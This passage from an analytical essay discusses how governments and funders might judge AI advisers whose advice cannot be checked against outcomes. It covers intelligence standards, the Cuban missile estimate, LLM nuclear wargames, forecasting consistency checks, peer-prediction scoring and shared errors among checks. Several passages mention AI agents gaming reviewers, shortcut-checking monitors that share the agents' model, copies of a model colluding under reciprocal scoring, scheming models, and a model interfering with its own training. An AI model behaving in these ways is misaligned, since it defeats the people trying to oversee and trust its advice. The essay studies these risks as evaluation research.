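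Chen and colleagues took some precautions against these problems. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. One AI monitor checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. These checks make it easier for people to find out what an agent did. But the monitor that checked for shortcuts ran on the same model as the agents, so it might miss mistakes that the model tends to make.

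## Geopolitical strategy: standards of analysis and simulated crises

Nobody can rerun a crisis between states the way reviewers can rerun an experiment whose result they doubt. Suppose the government follows its adviser and threatens to retaliate if the rival attacks its ally, and two months later the rival's troops go home. Several explanations fit the withdrawal, even though the threat appears to have worked.

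| What the rival intended | What the threat did | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|
| To attack | Persuaded the rival not to | No war |
| To frighten the ally without attacking | Nothing | No war |
| To attack, until unrest broke out at home | Nothing | No war |
| To leave after two weeks | Made the rival stay longer to avoid looking weak | No war |

How much credit the threat deserves depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose threats stop half of the rivals that intend to attack, and ignore the other explanations for now. An official who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the rival intended to attack would have expected a prevented attack with a 20 per cent chance, a war with a 20 per cent chance and a bluff with a 60 per cent chance. After two months without a war, that official should put the chance that the threat prevented one at

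20 / (20 + 60) = 25 per cent.

A colleague who began at 80 per cent should now say 67 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same fact, that peace held. This rules out a failed threat, but it doesn't help them choose between a successful threat and a bluff.

Evidence from inside the rival's government could help, but it may take decades to come out, and a leader who backed down has a reason to claim he never meant to attack. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) points out that states deliberately misrepresent their aims and actions. It suggests checking the steps of an AI system's analysis rather than trying to verify the outcome.

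### Standards for the analysis

US intelligence agencies already have written standards for judging analysis. The Belfer Center (2024) traces them to a 2004 law that drew on official inquiries into the 11 September 2001 attacks and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

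Suppose a memo says that the rival will probably withdraw if the government threatens it. Under these standards, the analyst has to do several things:

- **Describe the sources.** If the claim rests on one informant, the memo should discuss the informant's access and motives, and whether the rival might be feeding him false information.
- **State the uncertainty.** "Probably" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, and "highly probable" means 80 to 95 per cent. The analyst can also state a level of confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and not the chance of the event.
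- **Separate assumptions from evidence.** If the forecast assumes that the rival will believe the threat, the memo should say so and explain what would follow if it didn't.
- **Consider alternatives.** This is especially important when an unlikely event would have serious consequences, such as the rival attacking early because of the threat. The memo should also name signs to watch for, perhaps field hospitals moving towards the border.

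A reviewer can check all of this before anyone knows what the rival will do. But the standards also require accurate judgements, and nobody can check accuracy just by reading the memo. According to the National Intelligence University, the standards also didn't define confidence levels, so agencies have used them inconsistently.

The standards apply only to part of the AI adviser's work. Intelligence analysts describe a situation and its implications, and must not let a policy preference influence their judgements. The government could apply the standards to the adviser's claims about the rival, but would need another way to judge the recommendation. An AI system could also learn to produce source descriptions, alternatives and warning signs because reviewers look for them, even if they had no effect on its conclusion.

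### Do structured techniques help?

Agencies also train analysts in structured techniques, which are set procedures meant to prevent common reasoning errors. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece fits each explanation. The analyst chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it and doesn't count evidence in favour, because the technique is meant to counter confirmation bias.

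This rule can give odd results. If four reports strongly suggest an attack, a fifth conflicts with that explanation, and none of the five counts for or against a bluff, the technique would favour the bluff.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. They trained a randomly chosen half to use it and let the others work as they liked. Everyone had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The researchers could calculate the right answer, which was a tribe he had a 46 per cent chance of belonging to.

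Nine of the 25 analysts using the technique chose this tribe (36 per cent), compared with 8 of 24 in the other group (33 per cent). Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With so few analysts, the margin of error on the difference is about 27 percentage points, so the technique could still help or harm quite a lot. The results may be poor because the technique has no step for using the tribes' sizes. Only three analysts in the trained group used them, compared with 13 in the other group.

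Most of the trained analysts didn't follow the technique fully, and only five based their choice solely on evidence against each tribe. The study therefore tests the technique as analysts actually use it. The training seemed to help them recognise which facts were most useful, but it didn't make their answers more accurate.

Dhami and her colleagues argue that if the technique doesn't help with a puzzle this tidy, it is unlikely to help with messy real problems. That seems right for weighing evidence. But the puzzle listed every possible answer, so it couldn't show whether the technique helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. There is weak evidence that structured techniques help with this. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study, Artner, Girven and Bruce looked at a limited sample of intelligence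 publications. The minority that used such techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others, although some didn't make their main assumptions clear. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many possible outcomes.

### The missiles in Cuba

Careful analysis can still be wrong, as a US intelligence failure in 1962 shows. That summer the Soviet Union was sending large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), which concluded that the buildup was mainly meant to defend Cuba's communist government. It considered whether the Soviet Union would install medium- and intermediate-range missiles there, and judged this "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

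Sherman Kent, who ran the office that prepared the estimate, defended its reasoning two years later. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, admits that the conclusion was wrong but makes four main points:

1. The analysts had no good evidence of missiles by 19 September. The CIA's inspector general later found eight relevant reports among more than a thousand pieces of information. Kent thought that two or three of them should have caused alarm, but none had arrived in time.
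2. The analysts did ask whether the Soviet Union would base missiles in Cuba.
3. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed they knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Installing missiles would therefore have looked like a serious mistake.
4. It was a serious mistake. The United States reacted as the analysts had expected, and the Soviet Union had to remove the missiles. Kent writes that his office "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

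If the analysts' reasoning was sound by Kent's standard, that standard was arguably too weak. They had considered the correct answer and rejected it, on a question that could have led to nuclear war.

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, argues that Kent's analysts went wrong by never testing their assumption that Soviet leaders understood American anger over Cuba, and by imagining that Khrushchev thought like a rational Western leader. In fact, Khrushchev expected the missiles to be ready for use before the Americans found them, and thought the United States would then be afraid to act. Kent knew the danger of assuming that foreign leaders think like Americans, so Smith concludes that knowing about such traps isn't enough and recommends structured techniques.

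Writing down the assumption would probably have helped, because someone might then have asked for evidence. But a full analysis of competing hypotheses could well have reached the same conclusion, because it counts only the evidence against each explanation. On 19 September, the record of Soviet caution counted against missiles, while the buildup of defensive weapons fitted the official explanation.

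Condemning the estimate just because it was wrong would also be outcome bias. Kent recalls its judgement as "highly unlikely". If that meant a 10 per cent chance, such events should happen one time in ten. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* nevertheless calls the estimate one of the greatest blunders in the history of American intelligence. CIA director John McCone had warned in August that the Soviet Union would take the risk, but one correct warning doesn't prove his method was better.

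The estimate can still be faulted for doing little to help the president prepare. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear missiles so close to the United States would justify more spy flights and an explicit warning to Moscow. Kent objected to worst-case estimates because leaders would either stop listening or overreact. But analysts can call an event unlikely and also describe what would show that it was happening, as the present standards call for. Better standards would make an AI adviser's memo more useful in this way, though its main conclusion could still be wrong.

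### How simulated crises work

A government can watch what an adviser does in a simulated crisis instead of reading the adviser's analysis. People or AI systems play the leaders of opposing states. The organisers write a scenario, give each player a list of possible actions, and use rules or a referee to decide what happens next. They record the players' choices and often their reasons.

The organisers also have to decide what counts as good play, such as gaining territory, avoiding nuclear war or making the choices experienced officials would make. A player that wins territory by threatening nuclear war does well by one of these standards and badly by another.

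Kent was sceptical of such exercises. He describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin whose members included some former communists. The group soon produced perfect Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent thought no Soviet leader would have taken those solutions seriously. The participants could imitate communists in general without being able to predict what the actual Soviet leaders would do.

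### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers published some of the first crisis simulations with large language models in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries, and most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear war. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In 2025 researchers tested models on a set of foreign-policy decisions. The models differed widely from one another, and their advice also varied with the country they were advising.

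In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached certain levels on this scale.

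| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games with all-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large nuclear campaign in the other.

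GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. It also lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with deadlines. Payne can't be sure that the deadlines caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. But in one game GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then chose the nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, so a government that had watched only the first 18 turns would have thought it cautious.

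No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to give in, or that they treated every concession as a disaster for their reputation. The game may also have encouraged this, since every match had a winner and a loser, whereas real governments can sometimes both gain from a compromise.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead of whole games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers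 in total.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, a model from another Chinese developer. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. These rates are much lower than Payne's but not directly comparable, because Payne counts a whole game if a model used nuclear weapons even once, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers.

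Small changes could alter the advice. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The added sentences raised the nuclear rate for three models. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. A model's behaviour in a crisis also didn't predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed clearly on escalation, but none did on whether a country should try to acquire nuclear weapons.

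The language of the question can also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only one of two fictional countries had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The researchers used a game partly because several models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear attack when asked directly. A model's choices in the game may therefore differ from the advice it would give a real government.

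### Why a good game doesn't prove good advice

Simulations are useful for finding an adviser's tendencies. If it never offers a concession in hundreds of varied games, the government should suspect that the adviser's memo on the real crisis also leaves out concessions. The government can then ask for them explicitly or consult someone else. If adding a few sentences to a scenario makes the adviser recommend nuclear threats, officials should be careful about how they describe the real crisis.

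The government could also use simulations to try to test the recommendation itself, by running its own crisis 1,000 times with the threat and 1,000 times without it. Suppose the simulated rival withdraws in 70 per cent of the games with the threat and 50 per cent of the games without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The government can see both options tried in the same simulated crisis, which is impossible in a real one.

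But the margin of error applies only to the simulated rival. If the designers have misunderstood the real one, running more games will make the wrong answer more precise. If American analysts had built a simulation in September 1962 with a cautious Khrushchev who understood American anger over Cuba, he would have kept his missiles out of Cuba in game after game. The results would have seemed to confirm the estimate that the Soviets would not put missiles there.

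The government could vary its assumptions about the rival and see whether the threat still works. If it works against cautious, reckless and badly informed opponents, the government has more reason to make it. But someone has to think to include the right kind of opponent, and models may play different opponents too similarly. Payne reports that the models in Lamparth's 2024 experiment couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents.

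Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios have no correct answers and that giving different advice to different countries may be strategically appropriate. The study can't show whether recommending nuclear threats in 8 per cent of cases is better or worse than recommending them in 23 per cent. The lower rate is attractive because nuclear war would be so terrible, but a government that never made a threat might invite attacks.

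### Testing the tasks officials actually do

Pozniak and Sania searched the titles and abstracts of nearly 80,000 papers and found only 12 that directly evaluated AI for foreign policy or used a close substitute. Seven of these used strategy games. Governments may have secret tests that the search couldn't find, but researchers outside government have few published evaluations to draw on.

They propose that researchers start with the work officials do, divide it into smaller tasks and score a model on each one separately, instead of asking whether the model is good at foreign policy. The table gives examples from their proposal.

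| Task | What evaluators would score |
|---|---|
| Map the states involved and their interests | Coverage, sources, stated uncertainty, omissions |
| Detect signs of escalation | Calibration, false alarms, resistance to deception |
| Draw up policy options | Coverage of trade-offs, legal feasibility, peaceful alternatives, objections |
| Review the wording of an agreement | Accurate citations, treatment of ambiguity, obligations |

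For each task, the researchers would specify what the AI system does and when an official takes over. They would also specify which parts of the result can be scored directly, which need expert judgement and which nobody can settle. In the border crisis, lawyers could check whether each option on the adviser's list was legal. Regional experts could first list the trade-offs themselves, then count how many the adviser had covered.

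Pozniak and Sania also want to compare officials alone, the model alone and the two together. This matters because people who work with a good model may do no better than the model alone, as Recchia and colleagues found. Suppose officials alone cover six of the experts' ten trade-offs, the model eight and the two together seven. The model has helped the officials, but together they have missed at least one trade-off that it found alone. Repeating the comparison over several years could show whether officials were becoming too dependent on the model.

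This seems the most practical of the proposals for foreign policy, because a government could begin with its own past cases. It would catch an adviser that invents treaty clauses or offers only military options. But two memos that cover the same trade-offs, stay within the law and answer the main objections could get the same high score even if one recommends the threat and the other private talks. The government would still have to decide how likely the threat was to work and how much risk of war to accept.

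Scoring coverage could also reward advisers for listing everything. Kent warned that an analyst who names every possible danger is safe from criticism but of little use to someone who has to plan. An AI adviser could list 30 things the rival might do next and score well on coverage without helping the minister decide which ones to prepare for.

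## Consistency, agreement and shared errors

The government can ask its adviser several related questions and see whether the answers fit together, or ask several advisers the same question and see whether they agree. Neither check requires an outcome or a reviewer who knows the right answer, so the government can use both today, even for events decades away.

### Forecasts that can't all be right

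Suppose the government asks its adviser, in three separate conversations, what the rival's troops will do over the next three months. The adviser gives a 50 per cent chance that they will leave, a 40 per cent chance that they will stay without attacking, and a 25 per cent chance that they will attack. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 115. At least one forecast is wrong, though the government can't tell which.

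Probability theorists measure this kind of mistake with bets. If the adviser will trade at prices that match its forecasts, a bettor can sell it three tickets, one for each outcome, for a total of 1.15 euros. Each ticket pays 1 euro if its outcome happens. Only one ticket will pay, so the adviser gets back 1 euro and loses 15 cents whatever the rival does. This is called a sure loss, or a Dutch book.

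The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every sure loss exactly when it obeys the rules of probability. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this result to test AI systems. His measure is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each euro staked:

L(p) = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(oᵢ − pᵢ)], where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. In the example, the bettor does best by staking a third of a euro against each outcome, which guarantees a profit of €0.15/3 = 5 cents.

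The inconsistency could affect a decision even though the adviser isn't betting. Suppose the government will send reinforcements if the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. The adviser's direct answer, 25 per cent, supports sending them. But its other two answers leave only 10 per cent for an attack, which is below the threshold. The decision therefore depends on which questions officials happened to ask.

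People make this mistake too. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), when people estimate the probabilities of three or more possibilities that cover every case, their estimates tend to add up to more than 100 per cent.

### Changing the words or the facts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) extended the idea to other kinds of answer. An adviser's forecast shouldn't change when someone rewords the question. Some changes in the facts should move its answer in a known direction. If it gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage.

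They tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on 380 forecasting questions and their variants. They called a violation strong if it was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, this means that the two probabilities added up to less than 80 or more than 120 per cent. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9 per cent of those pairs, 12.5 per cent of the reworded questions, and 16.0 per cent of the questions about quantities that can move only one way, such as the 100-metre world record. It did worst on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, with strong violations in 58.8 per cent of cases.

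In another test, Fluri and his co-authors asked GPT-3.5, an older model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making some of the criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

An excellent adviser can still fail a consistency test. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person, but Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which makes no difference to the game, changed its estimated chance of winning by up to 69 per cent. An inconsistency proves that one of the adviser's answers is wrong, but it doesn't show that a human adviser would do better.

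### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

If consistency correlated strongly with accuracy, the government could use it to judge forecasts for 2050 without waiting for the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran ten kinds of consistency check and compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. The correlation between overall inconsistency and worse Brier scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure.

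The most informative check tested conditional forecasts. If the adviser gives a 50 per cent chance that the ally will ask for help, and a 60 per cent chance that the rival will withdraw if the ally asks, it must give a 30 per cent chance that both will happen. On one measure, violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for questions based on news articles. The simpler check on an event and its opposite was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

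These results are encouraging, but Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and better models tend to do better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. A forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. One that always says 50 per cent will never contradict itself about an event and its opposite, or about two wordings of the same question.

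Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and his co-authors adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the consistency checks that the adjustments targeted, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Training for accuracy may be more promising, since Andrews cites research in which it also made a model more consistent.

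In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies for a more recent system, built on GPT-5.1 with access to news. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite or a set of alternatives, and had the system forecast them all. The table shows how each remedy changed the results. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Remedy | Brier score | Violations of the rule that probabilities add up to 100% |
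|---|---|---|
| Train a second model to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average ten runs of the original system | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent on the measured rules but less accurate. The trained model used the reasons behind each forecast as well as the numbers, and without those reasons its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. So if the adviser's probabilities add up to 115 per cent, the government will probably learn more by asking why they conflict than by telling the adviser to correct the total.

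Officials should also ask the related questions separately. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple checks, including whether they gave bitcoin a lower chance of passing $220,000 than $200,000. Those outcomes belonged to the same event, so the models may have been able to compare them before answering.

### The same advice for every company

An adviser can also be too consistent. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina asked seven language models to choose between two business strategies (*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, 2026). Rogelberg reports in Fortune that the study involved 15,000 simulations and that the models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, 2026).

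The researchers used seven choices that companies often face:

- explore new business or exploit what already works
- centralise or decentralise
- plan for the short term or the long term
- compete with other companies or collaborate
- change radically or gradually
- offer something distinctive or sell a standard product cheaply
- automate work or use AI to help workers do it

They varied the company, from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the wording of the prompt, for example by asking for pros and cons. The models mostly favoured distinctive products, helping workers and planning for the long term, whatever the company, which suggests that their advice was not based on the company's details. Better prompts and more information about the company had only a limited effect.

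The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary, *AI Strategy Consulting*, adds that the models preferred long-term strategies even when short-term measures might decide whether a company survived. The models differed notably on only one choice, with ChatGPT tending to favour exploring new business and others leaning towards exploiting what already worked. When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended both options, such as a distinctive product at the lowest cost. Management scholars consider such mixtures risky because they leave a company without clear priorities.

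Romasanta and colleagues blame the training data, in which words like "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" sounds old-fashioned. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, similarly traces both the strengths and the failings of language models to how often things appear in their training data. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it varied the companies and the wording, not the training data.

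A smaller experiment in Choi's *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making* used six scenarios based on the history of the carmaker Tesla. The models chose technological leadership too often, and their choices changed when the scenario named the company. The change suggests a bias towards famous brands, but the name may also let a model draw on training data about what Tesla did and how it turned out.

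If a company would have received the same recommendation whatever it said about itself, the recommendation is no evidence that the strategy suits that company. The models in the business experiment would do well on a rewording check, because a fixed preference doesn't change with the wording. The experiment doesn't prove that any particular recommendation was wrong. Planning for the long term may be right for most companies, and a short description may give little reason to recommend anything else.

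The ministry should therefore test whether its adviser's advice changes when the relevant facts do. It could describe one region where employers want to train people but can't afford to, and another where they already train everyone they hire. In the second region, a subsidy to employers would mostly pay for training that would have happened anyway. An adviser that recommends paying employers in both regions, for the same reasons, has probably failed to account for the difference. To run this test, the ministry only needs to know in which direction the difference should shift the advice, not which policy is best for either region.

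Consistency checks can expose bad advice, but an adviser that passes all of them may still be badly wrong. Andrews points out that a model can be perfectly coherent while its beliefs and its goals are both "terrible". A physicist in 1880, for example, could have given coherent probabilities about the aether and still been wrong that it existed. Andrews also reports that GPT-3.5, a weak model by today's standards, made more consistent choices on simple budgeting tasks than people did in similar experiments.

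### Paying for honest answers

The foundation could instead ask several reviewers which programme to fund and see whether they agree. It shouldn't simply reward them for matching the majority, because a reviewer with an unusual opinion would then have a reason to hide it. Researchers have designed several scoring methods to remove that incentive.

Peer prediction scores a reviewer by how well their answer helps predict someone else's. Suppose two reviewers separately judge whether a proposal is promising or weak. The foundation knows from earlier proposals that when one reviewer finds a proposal promising, the other does too 80 per cent of the time, and that when one finds it weak, the other finds it promising 30 per cent of the time. The foundation uses the first reviewer's answer to forecast an 80 or 30 per cent chance that the second will find the proposal promising, then gives that forecast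 a Brier score.

A reviewer who finds the proposal promising and says so expects a loss of

(0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.64) = 0.16.

If the reviewer calls it weak instead, the expected loss is

(0.8 × 0.49) + (0.2 × 0.09) = 0.41.

A reviewer therefore does better by being honest if the other reviewer is honest, even though nobody ever finds out whether the proposal was good. But if both call every proposal promising, each has a loss of 0.04, which is lower than if both were honest. Some later versions compare answers across many questions so that a reviewer gets no reward for giving the same answer every time.

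*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The method measures how much one model's answer helps an expert model predict the other models' answers, and the paper reports that it resists deception by stronger models. It could expose a model that lies while the others answer honestly, but it would be much less useful if all the models had learned the same mistake.

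The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 40 per cent of researchers favour the programme on supervising capable AI systems, but the average prediction was 25 per cent. That answer scores ln(40/25) = 0.47. The other answer, though more popular at 60 per cent, scores ln(60/75) = −0.22. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

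The method favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign that others share it. Someone who favours supervision research will expect that view to be more common than others predict, so giving it honestly looks like the best choice. The proof requires many respondents who start with the same background beliefs and expect each other to be honest.

A common bias can defeat the method even if everyone is honest. Suppose 98 per cent of physicists in 1880 would have said that the aether existed, and physicists would have predicted that 97 per cent would say so. The believers would have scored slightly above zero. The doubters, who were right, would have scored ln(2/3) = −0.41, because they made up 2 per cent of physicists against a predicted 3 per cent.

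### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring is simpler. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), forecasters predicted what other forecasters would say. The government could ask two separate teams for the chance of war if it makes the threat and the chance if it doesn't, then score each team by how close it comes to the other team's typical answer. This scores both forecasts, including the one for the option the government rejects, which an ordinary scoring rule can't score.

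The teams have a reason to be accurate if each expects the other to aim for accuracy and they can't talk to each other. The most accurate answer is then the natural one for both to settle on, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains. Karger and his co-authors tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored with a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how much different policies would reduce a risk.

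The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try to be accurate, but it can't show that they will succeed where nobody can check the answer. The method discourages forecasters from correcting a mistake that they expect the other team to make. A forecaster who thinks the chance of war is 30 per cent, but knows that the other team will say 15, gets the best score by saying 15.

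The risk is greater with AI systems, because two copies of one model could predict each other's answers almost perfectly, whether or not those answers were right. If the government scored its adviser against a human panel instead, the adviser could raise its score by learning the panel's prejudices as well as its knowledge.

### Why five checks may be worth little more than three

Several imperfect checks can together give the foundation a strong one, but they can also all fail for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety. Suppose an AI agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look unlikely. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

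They give three sources of such shared errors. AI agents may have the same training data, training methods or internal parameters, human reviewers may have the same biases, and the research itself may rest on common assumptions and methods. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others are hidden. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

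A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose sound advice passes each of five checks 90 per cent of the time, and flawed advice passes each one 30 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the advice is sound by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Advice that began with even odds and passes all five has odds of

3⁵ = 243 to 1.

Now suppose that a tenth of flawed advice contains a kind of error that none of the checks is good at finding, so it passes each one as easily as sound advice does. The chance that flawed advice passes all five becomes

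(0.1 × 0.9⁵) + (0.9 × 0.3⁵) = 0.061.

Sound advice has a 0.9⁵ = 0.590 chance of passing all five checks, so the odds are 0.590/0.061, or about 10 to 1. Further checks of the same kind would add little, as the table shows.

| Checks passed | Odds if the checks are independent | Odds if a tenth of flawed advice passes like sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
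| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The odds in the last column can never exceed 10 to 1, because a tenth of flawed advice is as likely as sound advice to pass each check. Adding checks also means rejecting more sound advice. A foundation that required advice to pass all five checks would reject 41 per cent of sound advice.

Odds of 10 to 1 may be enough for choosing a research grant. But if a government deciding whether to risk a war relied on odds of 243 to 1 when the real odds were 10 to 1, it would be taking about 22 times the risk it thought it was.

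### Making errors less shared

A sixth check of the same kind would raise the odds in this example only from 9.6 to 9.9. A sixth check that catches hidden errors as often as other errors, and passes 30 per cent of all flawed advice, would raise them to about 29. Cutting the share of flawed advice with hidden errors from a tenth to a hundredth would raise the odds after five checks to about 71. The foundation should therefore look for checks that fail for different reasons.

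Consulting AI systems from different developers is the easiest way to try this, but it may not go far enough. The seven models in the business experiment came from several companies, yet they mostly favoured the same strategies. The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. The team of ten bots beat the best single bot in the spring tournament on Metaculus. Averaging ten runs of the same system also helped in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, but averaging can't remove a mistake that all the answers share.

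The advisers could also work from different information. The ministry might give one adviser its own records and another only published research from abroad. If both recommended paying employers, their agreement would be stronger evidence for that recommendation than if they had read the same files. However, each adviser would know less, and both could still interpret their evidence using the same mistaken theory.

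Using different methods probably helps most. A persuasive memo from the adviser could sway an expert review of the training subsidy. A randomised trial can mislead if it is too small, but the memo's persuasiveness doesn't affect its result, so the two methods are unlikely to produce the same error. The government has fewer methods to choose from. It can consult experts, stage a debate and simulate the crisis, but all three could rest on the same false belief about the rival, like the American belief in 1962 that Khrushchev was too cautious to put missiles in Cuba.

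Bowkis and colleagues mention mapping shared assumptions with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on others. They also suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies, to test how much of the research they had preserved. People would have fewer links to understand, but the new studies could repeat the original mistakes.

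The ministry could also measure how often its checks fail together by running all five on old recommendations that later proved flawed. If the checks are independent, about two in 1,000 of these should pass all five, compared with about 61 in the example with hidden errors. A count well above two would be a useful warning, but the test would include only mistakes that somebody had eventually found.

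## Whether good checkable work justifies trust in the rest

People can measure an adviser's mistakes only where somebody is able to recognise them. For everything else, a government or a foundation has to argue from the adviser's good work on questions it can check to the quality of its advice on questions it can't. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The adviser gives good answers where people can check them.
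2. The abilities that produced those answers also produce its unchecked advice.
3. The aims that produced those answers also produce its unchecked advice.
4. So its unchecked advice is probably good too.

People often reason this way about one another. A client who can follow an accountant's sums but not the tax law may take careful sums as a sign of sound tax advice. The first premise is true of some AI systems, which now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters. The second and third premises need more support.

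### Whether the same abilities carry over

Some ability probably carries over from checkable work to the rest. A system that accurately forecasts a rival's troop movements is likely to have useful knowledge of the rival's government and army, which should help it judge how the rival would react to a threat.

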